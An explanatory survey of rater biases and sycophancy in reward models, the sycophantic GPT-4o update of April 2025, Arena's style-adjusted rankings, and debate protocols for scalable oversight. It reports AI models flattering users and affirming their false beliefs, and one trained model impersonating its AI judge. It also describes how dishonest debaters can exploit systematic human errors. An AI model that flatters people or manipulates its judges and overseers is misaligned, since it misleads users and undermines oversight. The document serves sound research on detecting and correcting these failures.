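Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models had absorbed such tastes, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a previous one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers also generated several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of responses increased, sycophancy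 rose on the questions where agreeing responses had scored higher and fell on the rest.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. The developer subtracts a fixed penalty from the score of any response that agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.3 would keep the rate of flattery at 20%, where it was before training. They did not test this correction in training. Using it would require software that reliably detects agreement and someone who knows which of the users' beliefs are false.

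### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and started restoring the previous version the next day.

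The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither post includes figures, so it is unclear how much the thumbs data contributed.

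Before the release, OpenAI tried the new model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two responses, and usage. The same kind of feedback therefore helped both to train the update and to approve it. If users enjoy flattery, such a trial will favour a flattering model. OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy.

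Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI then promised to let behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a release even when user trials look good and the only evidence is testers' judgement. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned a trial phase for volunteers. In its earlier post, OpenAI had said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

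One episode doesn't show that expert testers are more reliable than users. OpenAI does not report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that caused no trouble. A developer could measure testers' reliability by asking them, before each release, for the probability that the company will have to withdraw the update, and then scoring their forecasts against what happens.

### A chatbot ranking with style held equal

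The best-known public ranking built on such choices is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, which started as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor enters a prompt, sees responses from two unnamed chatbots and votes for the better one. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group behind the ranking added style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

ln(odds that A wins) = s_A − s_B + γ × z

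Here z is the difference in length between the two responses divided by their combined length, then rescaled. Dividing by the combined length makes 20 extra words matter more in a response of 40 words than in one of 520. The coefficient γ is the effect of length on votes, and the analyst estimates it together with the chatbots' scores. The numbers of headings, lists and bold passages each have their own z and γ.

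Suppose chatbot V is usually wordier than chatbot T, and z is +1 when V's response is longer and −1 when T's is.

| | Comparisons | V wins |
|---|---|---|
| V's response is longer | 800 | 480 (60%) |
| T's response is longer | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| All | 1,000 | 540 (54%) |

V comes first in an ordinary ranking. With the length term, the two rows give

s_V − s_T + γ = ln(60/40) = 0.41

s_V − s_T − γ = ln(30/70) = −0.85

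Adding the equations and halving the result gives a score difference of −0.22, and γ is 0.63. With responses of equal length, V would win 44% of the time, so T comes first in the adjusted ranking. The calculation depends on the 200 cases in which T's response was longer. If V's responses had always been longer by the same proportion, it would have been impossible to separate the effect of length from that of quality using these two chatbots' results alone.

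In the real data, LMSYS estimated γ at 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. In an even match, one unit of length raises the win rate from 50% to 56%, and one unit of lists raises it to 51%. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because responses with more lists also tend to be longer.

The adjustment moved several chatbots a long way up or down the ranking:

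| Chatbot | Unadjusted rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

In 2025 Arena added emoji and tone to the adjustment. Responses with a very positive tone had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time, though some of that lead may reflect better content. With these added, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version of Llama 4 was customised to optimise for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

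### Whether good formatting is a bias

Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and a longer explanation may cover more. If so, voters who prefer such responses are judging well, and adjusting for length and formatting removes part of a chatbot's real quality from its score. LMSYS concedes that length and quality may be related in ways its analysis misses, and that choosing which features to adjust for is partly a matter of interpretation. Arena wrote in 2026 that rewarding style is not wrong, because communicating well is part of a chatbot's job.

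Researchers could measure how many votes headings add by inserting them in a random half of responses with the same content, but they would still have to decide whether those votes should count. The style-adjusted ranking estimates which chatbot people would prefer if all of them wrote in the same style. This is useful to a company that will reformat the text anyway, but the unadjusted ranking may be better for someone who will read the responses as written. Arena publishes both rankings for text, images, search and documents, according to its April 2026 dataset. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) also includes a style control.

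The adjustment addresses the worry that polished writing hides mistakes. Since July 2026, Arena has also measured mistakes directly. AI agents extract factual claims from a sample of responses, search the web and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena calibrates these estimates on a set of verified answers. An optional ranking weights factual accuracy at 25% and votes at 75%. The agents have checked more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 comparisons, and in the main text ranking 87% of the claims were true. Across chatbots, popularity and accuracy were only weakly correlated.

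The weak correlation doesn't prove that voters overlook errors, because a voter may knowingly prefer a useful response with one slip in it to a refusal that makes no false claims. The agents can also be wrong, so a vote that conflicts with their finding isn't necessarily a mistake. Arena's research, listed on its blog in September 2026, found that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. Fact-checking is a different task, but people should recheck a sample of the agents' findings for each developer's models.

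### Opposite wishes that produce the same choices

In the example with the false belief, flattery added 0.7 to a response's lead. That 0.7 could be all preference, if raters want praise and know they are getting it, or all error, if they want accuracy but mistake warmth for competence. Raters might also dislike flattery (−0.3) but be misled by it (+1.0). All three cases would produce the same choices, because the choices depend only on the total.

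Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They divide a person's behaviour into what the person wants and how the person turns wants into choices, including any mistakes. Two very different raters can then behave identically:

| What the rater wants | How the rater chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|
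| Flattery | Takes whatever best satisfies the wish | Picks the flattering response |
| No flattery | Takes whatever least satisfies the wish | Picks the flattering response |

The second rater is absurd, but no number of further comparisons would tell the two apart. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because reversing both what the rater wants and how the rater chooses takes almost no extra description. An explanation in which people want exactly what they choose and never make mistakes is among the simplest of all. A realistic account would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that the realistic account is more complex.

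In "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents", Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that separating people's preferences from their errors requires "normative assumptions". These are assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake, and observation alone cannot supply them. The two researchers don't consider the task hopeless, because people often agree about who is behaving irrationally and so must already share many such assumptions.

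### Assumptions and evidence that help

Some assumptions about error are hardly controversial, such as that a response shouldn't win because of its position on the screen. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in one type of comparison favoured the response on the left, so in May 2026 Arena added a term for position to the formula, as LMSYS had done for length. Responses from the same company as the earlier part of the conversation also had an advantage, and Arena added a term for that too. This second correction is more debatable, since such a response may continue the conversation better.

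*Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* presents a similar statistical method for AI judges. It estimates how much a judge favours longer responses or responses from its own model family, and how well judges would agree without those biases. The researcher still has to decide which influences are biases.

A broader assumption is that people usually choose what they want and make only random mistakes. This rules out the absurd rater, but it also makes every systematic error look like a preference, so raters who reliably mistake confidence for knowledge would appear to want answers that are confident but wrong.

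Items with known answers, like those used to test people who check AI, need a weaker assumption. A team can write two responses that are identical except that one gives a false date, and ask raters which is more accurate. Choosing the one with the false date is an error, whatever the rater's tastes. If the team also pads one of the two, chosen at random, it can see whether length misleads raters. If raters pick the accurate response 85% of the time when it is longer but only 65% when it is shorter, length is affecting their judgement of facts. The test can't determine how much accuracy should matter compared with warmth.

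A team can help separate raters' errors from their real preferences by giving them better information and asking again. Suppose 57% choose the flattering response at first, but only 45% do after reading a reliable explanation of why it is wrong. The 12-point drop probably reflects error by the raters' own standards, while many of the 45% who still choose the response may simply like it. This assumes that the second choice is closer to what raters want, which isn't always true. In an earlier experiment, freelancers who researched an AI's wrong answers became more confident in them. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that the order of questions changes how people describe their own values.

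A team can also estimate a separate γ for each rater. If the raters who most favor long responses also make more errors on items with known answers, that preference is probably misleading them. If they are as accurate as their colleagues, the preference is more likely legitimate. However, a hundred comparisons between equally good responses, with z at +1 or −1, give an estimate of one rater's γ that is accurate only to within about ±0.4.

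### Disagreement about values

Suppose a detailed chatbot beats a brief one in 60% of comparisons. Every voter might lean slightly towards detail, or 60% of voters might always want detail and 40% never. The Bradley–Terry score is the same in both cases because it uses one scale of quality for everybody. In the second case, training a single chatbot on that score would give 40% of people a style they dislike, although no voter had made a mistake. Collecting several votes from each person can distinguish the cases, because each person's votes would be mixed in the first and consistent in the second.

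In its first account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI similarly noted that no single default could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. It planned to let users choose between several personalities. That respects differences in taste, but it would not correct a false answer that a user enjoys.

Some preferences also depend on the request. In Arena's 2025 data, responses with a very negative tone beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask chatbots to make fun of them. Anyone who treated harshness as a defect would have counted those votes as errors.

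Arena's fact-checking separates error from opinion more clearly. The agents check a claim about a president's age but skip a claim that the president is doing a good job. Giving accuracy 25% of the weight is still a value judgement, and another organisation could reasonably choose 10% or 60%.

Removing unusual raters is riskier. Since September 2025, Arena has excluded votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns to remove arbitrary votes. A review team that does the same should first show these raters some pairs twice. Someone who votes at random will often contradict their earlier choice, while someone with an uncommon but real preference usually won't.

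### What to vary when people compare responses

An AI review team collecting preferences should hide which model wrote each response and randomize which response appears on the left. For a random subset, it should edit one response to change only its length, formatting or tone. If the edited version wins 57% of the time, about 400 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The team should also ask separately which response is more accurate and which the rater prefers, because a rater who knowingly prefers the less accurate response has not made a factual error.

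Shapira and colleagues suspect that sycophancy increases when people rate responses to their own questions, because they are likely to reward responses that share their misconceptions. Nobody has tested this yet, but a team could send a random half of the prompts to other raters and compare how often each group prefers responses that agree with a false belief.

To avoid the problem OpenAI had with user feedback, the team should keep at least one measure out of training and use it only to decide whether to release the chatbot. For example, the team could write questions that contain false beliefs, keep the correct answers on file, and score the chatbot on whether it corrects those beliefs.

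## A debate procedure that tolerates unknown human errors

A developer that trains an AI to draft long legal contracts needs someone to judge the drafts, but can't afford to have a lawyer read every passage. Debate needs far less human work. Two AI systems argue about whether a draft is correct, and a person answers only the small questions that decide the argument. If the person gets those wrong, the wrong AI can win. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025), written for the UK government's AI Security Institute, proposes a partial remedy in which a claim wins only if it would survive a limited number of human mistakes, wherever they occur.

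### From one large question to a few small ones

Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei introduced debate in 2018. In the version described here, an AI called Alice defends a claim and another called Bob attacks it. Alice breaks the claim into smaller claims that together support it. Bob picks one to dispute, Alice breaks that one down, and they continue until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

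Suppose the claim "this contract is sound" splits into ten claims, each of those splits into ten more, and so on for four levels. This produces 10,000 small questions at the bottom, but a debate that follows a single path needs a human to answer only one. Bob therefore has to find a false claim at each level. Researchers hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie, but a dishonest Alice may produce an argument so tangled that Bob can't locate the flaw. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

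Debate also needs correct human answers. Asking several people each small question and taking the majority answer removes random errors, which differ from person to person, but not shared ones. If a misleading phrase causes 80% of people to give the wrong answer, the majority answer from 15 people is wrong 99.6% of the time.

### The overruling rule

Irving's proposal starts from an assumption about how often people err:

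people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from μ

Here μ specifies a range of questions and how often each one comes up. Nobody needs to know which answers are wrong. The debate then runs as follows:

1. Alice and Bob receive the claim.
2. The developer saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff. Shown any small question, Cliff decides whether Bob may overrule the human answer to it. Cliff restarts from the same saved state each time, so its decisions can't shift as the debate unfolds.
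3. The developer shows Cliff a random sample of questions from μ, to check that it marks no more than a fraction ε of them. If ε is 1%, Cliff should mark at most about 100 of 10,000 sampled questions, give or take 20. Nobody has to answer these questions.
4. Alice and Bob debate. A person's answer to a small question counts unless Cliff marks that question, in which case Bob can replace the answer with any other.

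The copy is necessary because a full list of the marked questions would be too long to write down.

If Alice's claim is false, Bob can mark the questions that people get wrong and supply the right answers, so Alice's argument fails. If the claim is true, Bob can replace right answers with wrong ones, but Alice can still win if the claim has enough support. Irving concludes that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for the claim withstands errors in any ε-fraction of the answers.

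Suppose μ consists of 10,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule 100 answers.

| Alice's argument | After Bob's overrulings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve steps, all of which must hold | One step fails | Alice loses |
| A majority of 301 checks, 240 of them favourable | 140 favourable | Alice loses |
| A majority of 301 checks, 280 of them favourable | 180 favourable | Alice wins |

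Overruling an answer tests whether the claim depends on it. Bob gains from replacing correct answers too, so an overruling isn't evidence that the reviewer was wrong, and a team should never count it against them.

The rule makes winning harder only for Alice, so the developer should have her defend the claim that would do harm if people wrongly accepted it, such as "this contract is sound". If she had to prove the contract faulty instead, Bob could use the overrulings to protect a bad one.

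### Ordinary questions and the questions a debate produces

Suppose people would get 100 of 10,000 ordinary questions wrong. A debate that used 50 of the 10,000 at random would have a 60% chance of including none of those 100. But a dishonest Alice that has learned where people go wrong can build an argument from 50 of the 100. People would then be wrong on every question in the debate, even though their error rate on ordinary questions is still 1%.

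Something similar has happened with AI judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained without an opponent to persuade an AI judge learned to impersonate the judge and insert comments such as "The judge is convinced".

Irving therefore distinguishes the questions people normally receive from those that trained debaters produce. Each choice of μ has a drawback. If the 1% refers to the 10,000 ordinary questions, Bob can overrule all 50 wrong answers in the dishonest debate, but also all 50 right answers in an honest one, so no true claim could win with so short an argument. If the 1% refers to the questions that debates about this claim produce, Bob can overrule only about one answer in every two debates. More true claims would win, but the rule would be safe only if people were wrong on at most 1% of those questions, and their record on ordinary questions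 can't establish that.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about conversations between a person and a single AI. Because the AI's answers influence what the person asks next, a limit on errors has to hold whatever course the conversation has taken.

### How to choose ε

In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no answer key. Irving replied that a team of experts with more time can sometimes give more accurate answers, which provides some evidence about ε if the team also knows μ. For example, if a panel rechecks 300 randomly chosen answers and finds no errors, the error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. But if the panel shares half of people's mistakes, that limit rises to about 2%. More time doesn't guarantee better answers, since Recchia and colleagues found confirmation bias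 in people who had time to do research.

Irving's other suggestion, which Irving admits "isn't amazing", was to raise ε until the debates stop producing useful work, then lower it slightly. This shows how much protection a developer can get while keeping the debates useful, which may be less than people's errors require.

Wei Dai also worried that Bob could block true claims too easily. The questions that bear on any one claim are a tiny share of all possible questions, so Bob might overrule the answers to all of them and stay within the limit. This objection applies to the steps above, because Bob knows the claim before the developer makes the copy. Irving's reply didn't address it directly. A broad μ makes the problem worse, because 1% of a larger set covers more of the questions that matter to one claim.

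Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that a single error rate is too crude. People err more when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and manipulation pushes their errors in a predictable direction. A team could set a separate ε for each condition it can measure, such as the time of day, but manipulation is harder to measure because the debaters keep changing how they argue.

Irving also points out that Cliff may have to work out a great deal before the debate begins, and that it is unclear how much of the guarantee remains when the debaters have limited computing power.

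### Later theory: penalising fragile arguments

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) partially solves the obfuscated arguments problem for claims whose support is stable, meaning that small errors in the parts don't change the conclusion. It leaves systematic human error as an open problem.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun et al., 2026) simplifies this approach. Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support a method, and counts 66 that do. If her claim is false, at most 49 papers support the method, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Even if Bob doesn't know which ones she is wrong about, he can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding an error. If Alice counts only 50 supporting papers, a single error could make her claim false, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, Bob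 can point out that her argument is this fragile, and Alice loses.

If Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance at each of three levels, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim, and about 190 repetitions have a 95% chance. Checking every small question would take about 970,000 (99³) answers. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it relies only on asking people questions, without information about how they reach their answers.

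However, the proof treats the final human answer as correct. Under that assumption, an honest Alice never loses, so a single loss is enough to reject a claim. If people were wrong on 1% of the final questions, an honest Alice would have an 85% chance of losing at least one of 190 debates. The method also needs something like Irving's rule, but nobody has yet combined the two.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) do without Bob. A single AI reports the human answers that a long procedure would use, and a checker compares a random few with what people actually say. If more than 1% of the reported answers were false, 300 checks would probably find one. If fewer were false, the result would still be right, provided the procedure tolerates that many errors. The 1% is measured on the procedure's own questions, which avoids the mismatch with ordinary ones. To make a procedure tolerant,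 Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer of several people. That works for random errors but not for errors people share.

### How well people judge debates

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debates about little-known scientific topics. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Among people who instead questioned a single AI that argued for one of the statements, accuracy fell from 51% to 49%. The 9-point difference in final accuracy could be due to chance, because the groups had only about 90 and 80 members.

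Combining participants' verdicts into group votes weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Discussion after the debate produced no significant further gain. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved significantly, while Claude Sonnet 4 declined by an amount that could be due to chance.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether debaters can exploit human weaknesses. Each of 369 people read a debate about which of two suspects had committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or anchoring (exploiting the influence of what people read early on). These tactics moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The study was too small to show which tactics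 worked. The figure may overstate the effect of a typical attempt at manipulation, because the researchers kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge.

People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and the speaking order never changed within a story, so some of this gap may come from differences in how hard the stories were.

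Error rates around 40% are far above an ε of 1%. But these participants judged whole debates, whereas Irving's assumption concerns the small questions at the bottom of a debate. Neither experiment measured errors on such questions or let a debater overrule an answer.

### Separating a judge's skill from their threshold

Signal detection models could show whether a manipulation makes a judge worse at telling true claims from false ones or only more willing to accept claims. The judge marks every small claim in a debate as true or false and states their confidence, so each debate provides many trials. The measure d′ is higher when the judge is better at telling true claims from false ones. Suppose a judge rejects 70% of false claims and 20% of true ones in plain debates, which gives a d′ of 1.4. If jargon lowers these rates to 50% and 8%, d′ is still 1.4, and the judge has only become more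 willing to accept claims. If jargon instead lowers only the first rate, to 50%, d′ drops to 0.8.

A related measure, meta-d′, shows how well the judge's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If it is much lower than d′, the team shouldn't weight votes by confidence. Claims within one debate are related, so an analyst can't treat them as fully independent trials. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the same distinction between skill and threshold to AI overseers.

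These models need claims whose truth the researchers know. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets of long solutions in fields such as medicine, mathematics and programming, with expert notes on the errors in the flawed ones. The notes matter because a judge may reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason, such as a debater's specious argument, and a test that records only the verdict would count this as a success.

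Some of the notes are less reliable than others. For arguments that reached the right verdict on a program through faulty reasoning, human experts found the annotated error only 26% of the time. Recchia and colleagues suspect that some of these items are ambiguous. If a judge names a different flaw, a team should therefore have someone check whether that flaw is also real before marking the judge wrong.

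### Small questions that experts can't settle

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, doubt in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that breaking up a question always leads to easy ones. Their main example is assessing a new AI model's safety using many experiments. One of the smaller questions would be how relevant a given experiment is to whether the model secretly pursues its own goals, and experts may disagree about that too. Breaking up the question still helps if people judge the parts more accurately than the whole, but nobody knows how often they do in this kind of research.

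The answers are also correlated. Suppose ten studies suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten are misleading would be about one in ten million. If all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, that chance is at least 5%. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing methods, including debate, can't yet combine such answers properly.

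Irving's rule allows for correlated errors, because Bob can overrule any set of answers within the limit. But one false assumption could make far more than 1% of the answers wrong at once. The rule also treats each answer as right or wrong, but many answers in a safety assessment are probabilities.

### What to record when people judge debates

A review team can sample the questions its debaters produce, even if it can't define an ordinary question. It should save every small question, each person's answer and Cliff's decision about whether Bob may overrule it. An expert panel that sees neither the debate nor the original answer should then recheck a random sample. The team has to repeat this after each round of training, because the debaters may have found new weaknesses. It should report the error rate on the debaters' questions separately from the rate on ordinary work.

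The team should also randomise which side speaks first and, as in a label swap, give some questions to other people in different words.

To measure how ε affects the number of true claims Bob blocks, the team can run debates about solutions that experts have verified as correct, with ε set to 0, 0.5%, 1% and 2%. Debates about solutions with known flaws would show how many false claims still win.
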